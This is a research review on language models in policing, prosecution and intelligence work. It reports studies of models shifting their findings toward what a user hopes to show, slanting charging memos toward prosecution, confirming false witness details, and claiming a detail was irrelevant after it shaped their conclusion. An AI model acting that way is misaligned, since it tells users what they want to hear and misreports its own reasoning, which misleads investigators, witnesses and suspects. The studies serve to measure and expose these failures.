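A user can also influence a model by saying what they hope to find. For *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Ryan Allen and Aticus Peterson created five years of price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They added price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments of the merged hospitals and none in the other three. The average effect at the end of the period was 4.17%. Because the effect grew gradually, a sound but simple analysis of the whole period would find about 2%.

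Fourteen models analysed the data with their own code. In one prompt, the researchers asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In two others, they told the models that the user wanted to show either that hospitals do or that they do not. They ran most models 30 times on each prompt, then repeated the exercise with the same numbers relabelled as shop revenues.

The third prompt pushed the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 strongly towards zero, while the second generally inflated the estimates of the best-performing models. The paper shows the sizes of these shifts in charts, without a table. The pattern also appeared in the shop data and in a nine-point score for the quality of the analysis.

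A user who says "I want to show" something may be asking for a one-sided argument, as a prosecutor might. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimates. The prompts also seem to have affected the choice of method, since models were more likely to use the right one when it would help the user's case. The right method for these data allowed for the gradual build-up in prices. Few models used it, and those that did were mostly leading models that had been asked to show a rise.

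The paper's larger claim is that accuracy and stability trade off, so that the models best at finding the right answer are often the easiest to push away from it. The charts support this for the four leading models, but the evidence for a general rule is weak because the paper covers only fourteen models and reports no correlation between the two measures.

The paper's measure of stability may also exaggerate the trade-off. For each department, it divides the drop in the estimate by the estimate from the neutral prompt. A fall from 8% to 4% in cardiology therefore scores 0.5, but so does a trivial fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. An accurate model should produce estimates close to zero for the three departments with no real effect, so trivial changes like this could inflate its scores. A cruder analysis that wrongly found a 4% rise in every department would be less affected. The measure also covers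 only pressure towards finding no effect, and a model that already found no effect under the neutral prompt has no estimate to lower.

The leading models' raw estimates, which do not have the first of these flaws, also fell. The study is therefore good evidence that a user's stated goal could sway the strongest models of late 2025, but much weaker evidence that they were swayed because of their strength.

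### Meeting analytic standards

Tests with known answers mostly grade conclusions, while intelligence agencies also grade the written reasoning. John Borek and Seth Marcotte compared Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts using the US intelligence community's rating scale for the tradecraft standards in Directive 203, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026).

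The models scored best on communication tasks, which included analysing alternatives, explaining why a finding matters and arguing clearly. They did poorly at describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgements. The university's summary gives neither the scores nor the versions tested, so it does not show how far the models' scores were from those of the human analysts.

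The models were better at setting out alternatives than at assessing evidence, which they did badly. This could mislead a reader, because an analysis of alternatives is only as good as the assessment of the evidence it compares. In the Morin case, a model might have written a clear section on other possible suspects while still treating the dentist's office and the Jessops as independent sources.

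### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models are usually better at reaching the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. In the number puzzle, larger Qwen3 models succeeded more often than smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of all. The leading models were also the most accurate on the hospital data when given the neutral prompt.

Capability is a much poorer guide to how accurate a model will be once the user suggests an answer. Xiao and Yu tested two OpenAI models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers as the more capable, lost almost as much accuracy as Luna. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5, the smallest, lost accuracy while Sonnet and Opus did not, which suggests that capability sometimes helps. Results differed more between developers than between models from the same developer, perhaps because developers train their models differently.

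One kind of hint can sway a model when another does not. Sonnet 4.6 lost no detectable accuracy when a user offered a tentative guess, but it changed 11% of its correct verdicts after seeing the expert's note. Good results with tentative users therefore do not show how a model would respond to a senior detective who is sure of the culprit.

Reasoning before answering helps some models a great deal. In the test by Sadhu and colleagues, it reduced Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and overturning facts from 67 percentage points to about 1 on problems with general rules and exceptions. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but it had a gap of 67 points on the same problems and almost none on problems about categories and subcategories.

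Many of these models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, most of the others in the number puzzle from 2025, and the newest ones in the hospital study from late 2025. Their exact scores are weak evidence of how the strongest public models of December 2026 perform, and none of these studies tested those models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The most closely related model in any of the studies is Claude Fable 5, but Xiao and Yu excluded it from the test that included the user's guess because it returned too many empty answers.

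However, GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.7, both 2026 models, were among the worst affected in their respective tests, so the improvements of the previous two years had not eliminated the problem. The gap between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 also means that an agency could make its assistant much more or less likely to follow a detective's hunch just by changing its model.

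## Language models tested on police files and criminal cases

A model can also lean towards one outcome when nobody has told it about a hunch. Pulvino and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would treat Black and White suspects differently when it drafted memos on whether to charge them. The suspect's race changed its scores by less than half a point out of 100. But the average score favoured prosecution for both groups, even in many cases with legal problems.

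### The charging memos

The researchers obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and chose 20 at random. Each described an arrest for a low-level offence, such as shoplifting or drug possession. The researchers then wrote a second version of each report that contained a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as an inconsistency that left the main evidence intact. Four were moderate and cast doubt on some of the evidence, and eight were severe enough to undermine the whole case.

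Each version appeared with 30 names for the suspect, half typical of Black men and half of White men. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of OpenAI's early ChatGPT models, every variant 30 times with each of four prompts, and it wrote more than 140,000 memos.

Two of the prompts came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, one short and one detailed in each case. All four asked for a memo and a score. High scores favoured prosecution, and low ones favoured dropping the case or, in most of the prompts, sending the suspect to a diversion programme instead of court.

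Average scores were above the midpoint of 50 for almost every report and prompt, and fell below it only when the report contained a serious flaw. A report on a pupil caught at school with a marijuana vape averaged 68.5, and one on someone accused of shoplifting $13 of goods averaged 70.9. Many American prosecutors now divert or dismiss such cases.

When the report had no planted flaw, the detailed prosecutor prompt produced scores 6.6 points higher than the detailed defence prompt did. For the short prompts, the difference was 3.3 points. The table shows how much each kind of flaw changed the score, as calculated from the coefficients of the study's fullest statistical model.

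| Planted flaw | Detailed prosecutor prompt | Detailed defence prompt | Short prosecutor prompt | Short defence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | −4.1 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Moderate | −6.1 | −5.8 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Severe | −31.7 | −35.2 | −27.7 | −15.0 |

In one police report given to the model, officers had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, which the US Constitution protects. They searched him and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs because the search was unlawful, which would leave almost no case. The model did not mention this and recommended prosecution, citing the "seriousness of the offense" and the "public interest in prosecuting drug-related crimes".

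In other memos the model identified the problem but did not account for it in its conclusion. In one, it told a defence lawyer that prosecution was likely while acknowledging that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. The model did better when the flaw was obvious. For example, it recommended dismissal when a report stated that the police had identified the wrong people.

Pulvino and colleagues also report that 36% of the memos that noted a legal issue still recommended prosecution. That figure is less reliable than the examples because the researchers identified legal issues by searching for keywords. Their list included "accused", "footage" and "weak", but not "unlawful search" or "Fourth Amendment". A memo would therefore count as noting a legal issue if it merely called the suspect "the accused", and the keywords might miss a warning about an unlawful search.

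### Default tilt or sycophancy

A sycophantic model would probably rate a case as strong when the user is a prosecutor and weak when the user is a defence lawyer. The scores moved in that direction when the reports had no planted flaw, but only by three to seven points. Those reports averaged well above 70, so the scores would have favoured prosecution even if the user's role had no effect.

With the short prompts and a severe flaw, the effect of the roles reversed, and the score was about nine points higher for the defence lawyer than for the prosecutor. This is hard to explain as an answer tailored to please either of them. Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model's lean came mostly from its training and its developer's choices, and only slightly from the user's role.

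The researchers suggest that prosecutors' language dominates the text models learn from. Police reports, charging documents and press releases present the case against a suspect, and journalists repeat much of it. Defence lawyers usually avoid publicity for their clients, and cases that prosecutors drop leave few documents. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The comparison between roles has a serious weakness because the two lawyers asked different questions. The prosecutor asked whether to file charges, while the defence lawyer asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. A high score for the defence lawyer could therefore correctly forecast charges in a case that nobody should bring. The nine-point difference might even reflect an assumption in the model that prosecutors pursue weak cases. A better test would have both lawyers ask whether the evidence justified charges,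 so that only the user's role changed.

### How strong the evidence for a tilt is

The short and detailed prompts are also hard to compare. Short prompts produced scores about 11 points higher for the defence lawyer and 7 points higher for the prosecutor, which the researchers attribute to the lack of context. But the prompts differed in other ways, any of which could have affected the scores. The short prompts used a scale that ended at 10, while the detailed ones used a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 defined as a balanced case. The short prosecutor prompt offered a choice between charging and dismissal, while the detailed one also mentioned diversion and limited resources.

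Every report involved an arrest, so the police had already decided they had grounds to act, and their account was the model's only input. The study does not compare the memos with what prosecutors did in the 20 cases. If local prosecutors charged nearly all of them, high scores for the original reports would match ordinary practice. A critic could still object to charging a pupil over a vape, but the model's scores cannot settle that policy disagreement.

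The flawed reports are better evidence, since a competent lawyer would want the flaw taken into account. Even so, the small deductions for minor flaws may be right, because the researchers designed those flaws to weaken the case only slightly. The deductions for moderate flaws look too small, but they come from only four reports. The most worrying result is probably that, with the short defence prompt, flaws that should have defeated the case led to a deduction of only 15 points.

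The study is smaller than its number of memos suggests. Submitting a report hundreds of times shows precisely how the model responds to that report, but 20 incidents from three cities cannot represent American policing. The study provides good evidence of a tilt in this model for minor thefts and drug offences that led to an arrest, but little evidence about murder investigations or complaints that the police are still deciding whether to pursue.

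### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Pulvino and colleagues predict that newer models will reason better about the law but have biases of their own.

The closest test of recent models uses 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict these decisions from the case facts. Prosecutors had either charged the suspect or declined to for one of three reasons: the evidence was insufficient, the suspect was not criminally liable, or the offence did not merit punishment.

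The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A model scores well on an outcome if it finds most of the cases with that outcome and is usually right when it predicts that outcome.

| Model | Prosecuted | Not prosecuted (all reasons) | Insufficient evidence | Not liable | Punishment not merited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
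| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The first two columns don't necessarily show a strong tilt towards prosecution, because most of the cases were prosecutions and F1 scores tend to be lower for rarer outcomes. Suppose 90 of 100 suspects were charged, and a model predicted 90% of both groups correctly. It would wrongly predict that nine of the charged suspects had not been charged, and that one of the uncharged suspects had. Its F1 score would be 0.94 for prosecution and 0.64 for non-prosecution, although it was equally accurate with both groups.

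In a further experiment by Lu and colleagues, on how much models should reason before answering, all five models tested scored higher on non-prosecution than on prosecution. The mix of cases was probably different, so the study cannot show whether recent models favour prosecution. Most of the models were much better at recognising weak evidence than at recognising that a suspect was not liable or did not deserve punishment. The vape and $13 theft cases require a judgement about whether the suspect deserves punishment.

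The way a developer organises a model's work can also affect whether the model is biased, and in which direction. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) asked small open models to decide whether defendants were guilty. One test used Chinese criminal cases, some of which other researchers had rewritten so that the defendant was innocent.

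| How the model worked | Innocent defendants called guilty | Guilty defendants called innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 30% | 70% |
| Listed the elements of the crime first | 56% | 22% |
| Followed three legal steps | 18% | 78% |
| Did both | 53% | 4% |
| Did both, with a defence-lawyer role added | 11% | 34% |

When the model answered directly, it leaned towards acquittal, contrary to what the charging-memo study might suggest. It called 30% of both innocent and guilty defendants guilty, so its verdicts gave no information about guilt. They had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the phone record in the warehouse case. When asked to list the elements of the crime and follow the legal steps, the model correctly identified far more of the guilty defendants, but it also convicted more than half of the innocent ones.

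In the last set-up, the same model also played a defence lawyer who challenged each stage of the reasoning. The model became about six times as likely to convict a guilty defendant as an innocent one, up from less than twice as likely. Its acquittals became less reliable, because it now acquitted a third of the guilty defendants. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that adding the lawyer mainly shifts the model's threshold for convicting and does not improve its reasoning.

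They also tested their system on 3,412 Korean cases. An earlier system, which other researchers had trained partly on artificial cases of innocence, called 83% of the acquitted defendants guilty, compared with 17% for the version with the defence lawyer. These cases were real acquittals, so a system that acquitted everyone would have scored perfectly. The result is good evidence that the earlier system was heavily biased towards guilty verdicts, but it doesn't show how many guilty people the new one would acquit.

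### Personal details in murder mysteries

A model without a general lean towards guilt might still lean towards a particular suspect. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) tested this in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?* using murder mysteries stripped of personal details. They added details about a character's race, gender or relationship with someone else in the story, then checked whether these changed the models' reasoning or conclusions.

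Every model the researchers tested was affected. Relationships, especially hostile ones, had much more influence than race and gender, which had relatively little. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models were more stable than much larger ones. The researchers suggest that developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships.

They treat the added relationships as irrelevant, but in a real investigation a hostile relationship can be evidence of a motive. The dismissed employee's angry message is a reason to look at him more closely, though not to stop looking at the owner. A model that gives some weight to hostility is therefore not necessarily wrong. Whether it gives too much depends on how often people with such a grudge commit the crime, compared with people without one.

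All the models sometimes stated that a detail was irrelevant to the judgement when it had already influenced their conclusion. A detective who read in the model's reasoning that the grudge was irrelevant might trust the conclusion more. In other cases the models kept the right conclusion, but the detail still affected the reasoning they gave for it, which a test that graded only the final answer would miss.

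*Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (2026) tested ten models on murder mysteries in which they had to pick the culprit from a set of suspects. A procedure borrowed from investigators beat general-purpose reasoning methods with every model. Once the models had filtered the information, organising the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the remaining improvement. However, the researchers supplied the possible answers, as in the main trials of ACH.

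### Questions based on police manuals

Officers also ask assistants what they should do, and an incomplete answer can leave a bad plan unchallenged. For *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) wrote 75 questions based on South Korean police manuals and put them to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models had to answer as an officer preparing for a shift. A language model and police experts graded the answers from 1 to 5.

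GPT-4 scored 2.69 overall, Claude 2.83 and Gemini 3.06, compared with 3.88 for answers taken from the manuals. The difference was larger for factual accuracy, where the models scored between 2.60 and 2.98, compared with 4.15 for the manuals. GPT-4's and Claude's answers were almost as readable as the manuals', and Gemini's were slightly more readable, so an officer could not easily tell from the writing that the advice was worse.

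Some answers contained no factual errors but left out the required procedure or a warning that an arrest might be unlawful. Like the memo about the man with the flyers, these answers could pass a sentence-by-sentence check.

The study does not show whether the models accept an officer's theory, because the questions were about procedure and did not suggest a suspect. A researcher could test this by asking a model how to arrest someone when the facts do not justify an arrest, and checking whether it objects. The grades are also approximate. The grading model was given the manual's answer beside each response, so it may have favoured responses that resembled that answer, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of the police experts.

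### From memos to charges and convictions

None of these studies had a prosecutor or detective use the models' output on a case, so they cannot show whether anyone would face charges because of it. A prosecutor who read the memo about the flyers might spot the unlawful search at once. Another might accept the recommendation because of automation bias, or might have decided to charge the man before opening the memo.

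The effect of a memo recommending charges would also depend on the office's usual practice. It would change nothing where prosecutors already charged everyone caught with crack cocaine, but could lead to many more prosecutions where they usually sent first offenders to treatment. Pulvino and colleagues see such a shift as a threat to democracy, because American voters elect most local prosecutors and may choose one who promises to stop charging minor offences. An office could reduce that risk by including its policy in the prompt, but the researchers did not test whether the model would follow it.

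A tool could increase prosecutions even if its memos were perfectly balanced. If it saved prosecutors several hours a week, they might use the time to pursue cases that they would otherwise have dropped.

The faulty memo could lead to a charge without leading to a conviction, because a defence lawyer could challenge the search and get the case dismissed. However, more than 90% of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so a judge may never examine the search. If the defence lawyer used a similar tool and read only that prosecution was likely, the client might plead guilty before anyone noticed the flaw. Researchers could begin to measure these effects by giving some prosecutors only the police reports and others the reports with a memo, then comparing whom they chose to charge.

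## Experiments on people working with AI assistants

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which prosecutors, detectives or intelligence analysts worked through a realistic file with a slanted AI summary. Researchers have studied parts of the process separately: what witnesses remember after using a chatbot, how people word their questions, which advice officials follow, and whether AI recommendations help people review real court files.

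### Witness statements written with a chatbot

Christine Jessop's mother and brother changed their account of when they got home after two detectives suggested a later time. A chatbot that helps a witness write a statement could also change the witness's account by suggesting details or treating a guess as a fact.

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a silent 36-second surveillance video of a suspected robbery in a convenience store. Someone in a helmet comes in, people fall down and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote witness statements with the help of GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot, and the other 15 used a version the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. This version would ask what colour a vehicle was, for example,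 but not whether it was red.

An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video. The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 with the ordinary chatbot and 24.20 with the guided one. The test may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since guessing "yes" or "no" on every question would have produced a score of about 25.

Users of the ordinary chatbot did view the intruder less favourably than users of the guided one, averaging 8.15 and 10.00 respectively on a scale from 3 (least favourable) to 21 (most favourable). This is weak evidence of an effect, because the researchers compared the groups on four measures of opinion. Even if which chatbot people used made no difference, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance of a gap this large on at least one measure. Nobody wrote a statement without a chatbot, so any effect could have come from the ordinary version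 hardening opinions or the guided version softening them.

In the guided group, people who felt they had seen the event clearly tended to remember more of it. In the other group, people who felt this way tended instead to think the chatbot was more accurate. This difference matters when judging how far to trust a witness, but both correlations are rough because the study had so few participants.

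In interviews, users of the ordinary chatbot said they had noticed when it added sounds to the silent video. They were much less sure about plausible additions, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant said that if you start in the wrong direction, the chatbot "will let you go further down the road".

An earlier study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found a larger effect using a chatbot built to mislead. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three-quarters of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered on a form, some answered a scripted chatbot,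 and the rest answered a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to confirm the false details and elaborate on them.

| How people answered the misleading questions | False details they remembered as true | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| They were not asked them | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| On a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| To a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| To a GPT-4 chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

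The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference of about 10 points between them comes from GPT-4's replies. The difference between the scripted chatbot and no questions was 16 points, which suggests that the leading questions misled participants more than the agreement that followed. Some replies went well beyond agreement. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, GPT-4 answered that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing one.

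The study shows that a chatbot can give a witness false memories, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would. The relative effect also shrank over time. At first, the GPT-4 group remembered more than three times as many false details as the people who had answered no misleading questions. A week later it was less than twice as many, because the comparison group's number had nearly doubled. The GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the comparison group.

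Becky Milne and Brandon May, who study police interviewing, wrote in 2026 that in their unfinished research, witnesses who used sycophantic AI systems that validated and elaborated on their accounts remembered less accurately and made more errors. They have not yet published figures.

### How people word their questions

Detectives who did not see a crime have no memory of it that could be distorted, but they still choose which questions to ask. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of how people's beliefs affect their searches and how those searches affect their beliefs.

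The researchers began by asking people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. The search terms leaned only slightly towards people's beliefs. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 when the researchers chose the topic, and reached 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Most terms were neutral, and the share that favoured one side ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

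Most people who did use a one-sided term seem to have wanted the right answer rather than reassurance, like most of the 557 people who tried to solve Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. In the food and drink study, only 8% of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result.

One-sided questions had a larger effect on what people believed afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the opposing view, yet people who read answers to opposite queries ended up about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices. Because assignment was random, earlier beliefs cannot explain the gap. In another experiment, Dutch students who searched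 Google for the health benefits of caffeine were more likely to choose a caffeinated energy drink to take home than those who searched for its risks (52% compared with 36%).

In a small study of 130 people, those who ran a second search of their own stayed at least as close to their original beliefs as those who ran one. It helped more to ask people, before they searched, how the opposite search term might have changed their view. This reduced the gap between the two sides from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. Brenner and colleagues had reduced bias by a similar proportion by asking students how strong the other side's arguments would be.

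Leung and Urminsky then changed the answers instead of people's questions. In the last of these experiments, 793 people asked a chatbot, in their own words, how age affects mental ability. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives along with pros and cons. People who received the broader answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40), and the two groups rated their answers as equally useful and relevant.

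The broader answers changed people's minds, but the researchers did not measure whether they made anyone more accurate. People with no stake in a question about ageing can also easily accept a balanced answer, whereas a detective who has asked for evidence to support a warrant might be more irritated by a paragraph on other suspects.

### Two ways to misuse advice

Even when an assistant mentions another suspect, the detective can dismiss the suggestion. Selective adherence predicts that people will ignore correct advice they do not want to hear. Automation bias predicts the opposite mistake, that they will follow wrong advice.

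Suppose an officer decides 100 yes-or-no questions. The officer's first view is right in 70 of them, and an AI tool that works independently of the officer is right in 80. The table shows what would happen if each bias were complete.

| Cases | Officer's first view | Tool's advice | Decision with automation bias | Decision with selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
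| 14 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 24 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

With automation bias, the officer makes 20 mistakes, the same number as the tool. With selective adherence, the officer makes 30, the same number as without the tool, but is more confident because the tool agreed in 62 cases. Some of that extra confidence is justified, because the officer is right in 56 of those 62 cases, but it would not be if the tool's answers had merely repeated a view contained in the officer's question. A tool that always agreed would leave the officer with 30 mistakes under either bias, and with more confidence in all of them.

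An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can be misleading, because someone who ignores all unwelcome advice will look appropriately sceptical. Researchers also need to include good advice that people do not want to hear.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both biases in the Netherlands. They gave members of the public a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, alongside evidence that contradicted it. People were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This is a narrow test, since people might defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

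In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers did not find this pattern in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

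Those experiments concerned stereotypes, but a study of 124 Dutch police officers comes closer to testing a theory about a case. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave the officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Because they did not follow the system blindly, they might catch some of its mistakes, but it would have been unlikely to change their minds when their intuition was wrong.

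Trusting advice more when it fits what you already know can be reasonable. An experienced officer's intuition is evidence, and a recommendation that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees. To show that officers rely too heavily on intuition, an experiment would need cases with known answers, so that researchers could count how often officers rejected good advice.

Explanations do not seem to solve the problem. Selten and colleagues found that explaining the recommendations had no effect on officers' trust in them. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of retired police officers and members of the public, explanations combining text and visuals increased the former officers' trust in a predictive policing tool but did not improve their decisions.

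Judges also seem to keep much of their independence. *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on AI and judicial decisions, focusing on tools that assess the risk defendants pose. It concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Selective adherence could explain this, but judges may also have had good reasons to disagree with the tools or already known the information the tools provided.

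Most of these experiments used systems that give a prediction or recommendation, which an official can compare with their own view. But if an assistant's summary leaves out the van, the detective sees no unwelcome advice to reject.

### Law students reviewing debt claims

The best evidence that an assistant can make people more accurate on real files comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the company that sued them collect the money. Only 6% of the people sued over debts respond, and the county's main trial court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in these cases. Its lawyers spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

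Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the request, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to check each requirement. It retrieves the relevant pages and extracts quotations, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find in the original document. The model then uses the remaining quotations to write a recommendation and a short explanation. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 real cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. About half the students worked with the assistant.

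Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. The table covers the five requirements that some of the cases failed to meet. Each arrow goes from the result without the assistant to the result with it.

| What the students checked | Reviews of defective cases | Accuracy | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 32 | 78% → 88% | 91% → 97% |
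| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 68% → 63% |
| Whether the request matched the original complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 61% → 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% → 95% | 79% → 86% |
| Who had owned the debt | 6 | 88% → 93% | 50% → 50% |

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the assistant, 57% of the students' objections about the payment date were justified, compared with 41% without it. The last column matters more for judging whether an assistant hides problems. Its results are encouraging but based on small numbers, and the change in the address row is a single case. The software also counted a requirement as met if a student ran out of time, which may have made the slower, unassisted students look worse at finding defects.

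The students showed some automation bias. They caught most of the assistant's errors, but where it was wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than students who worked without it. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

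All the students with the assistant saw its quotations, so the trial does not show whether the quotations helped. Their effect is worth testing because, in the study described earlier, citations made physicians much more likely to accept wrong advice.

The assistant's instructions were to check whether each legal requirement was met, so what it looked for did not depend on anyone's suspicion. A detective has no comparable list of possible culprits to give it. The assistant also saw only the court file, which came almost entirely from the company seeking payment. It could point out a missing date, but it could not discover that the debtor had already paid.

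Worledge and colleagues call their trial conservative, because the students had a checklist and more time than court staff do. Even without the assistant, the students rejected more bad cases than the court had. But experienced staff might use the assistant differently. The students had only 12 cases, and some staff might stop checking the assistant's quotations after a few hundred.

An assistant that only summarises documents may be less useful than one that highlights important passages. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. When they got only AI summaries, they were neither faster nor better. Highlighting also keeps readers in the original document, where they might notice something the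 software missed.

### Judges in Pakistan

A much larger trial used working judges and their own caseloads. Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first group got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second got JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training.

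JudgeGPT was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for Pakistani courts. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, it searches about 128,000 court rulings and 943 laws, picks the ten most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before.

Judges who received the assistant and the targeted training resolved 6.3% more cases. They averaged 56 logins and 212 prompts, compared with 10 and 25 for judges who had the assistant but only general training. The judges seem to have used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The targeted training appears to have moved them towards using it to improve their text and away from asking open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer takes longer to spot.

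The trial is good evidence that an assistant can speed up real courts, but it was not designed to test whether the assistant's slant affected judges' decisions. Such a test would need to compare a slanted assistant with a balanced one, and both groups with an assistant in this trial had the same one. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, also included measures of quality based on the judges' written rulings. These could reveal weak reasoning, but a ruling can be well written and still rest on a search that missed the best precedent for the losing side.

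The Los Angeles trial measured accuracy on real files, but its participants were students. The Pakistani trial used professionals but did not give them cases with known answers and a wrong first theory. Neither trial shows how often detectives would stick with a favoured suspect after an AI assistant found evidence pointing elsewhere.

### Why user satisfaction is a poor guide

Agencies usually try software before they buy it and ask staff whether they liked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people tend to like assistants that agree with them. Their two experiments involved 1,604 people and concerned personal quarrels. In one, participants read about a dispute and then saw an AI response that either supported their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, participants discussed a conflict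 from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In both experiments, people rated the quality of agreeable answers about 9% higher.

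Detectives may care less about hearing that they are right about a burglary than people do about a quarrel with a friend, because the burglary might not involve their self-image. A 9% difference is also small enough that a faster or better-designed product could outweigh it. But an agency that used user ratings to choose between two otherwise similar assistants would tend to buy the more sycophantic one. Experience on the job might not correct the mistake, because that assistant would still be right whenever the user's first theory was right.

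Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that a better assistant need not be unpopular, since people found broad answers as useful as narrow ones. Their chatbot added other perspectives, whereas the less agreeable one in Cheng and colleagues' study challenged people's view of their own behaviour. A buyer could test which reaction to expect by giving staff closed cases in which the first suspect turned out to be innocent, then recording how many changed their minds and how they rated the assistant.

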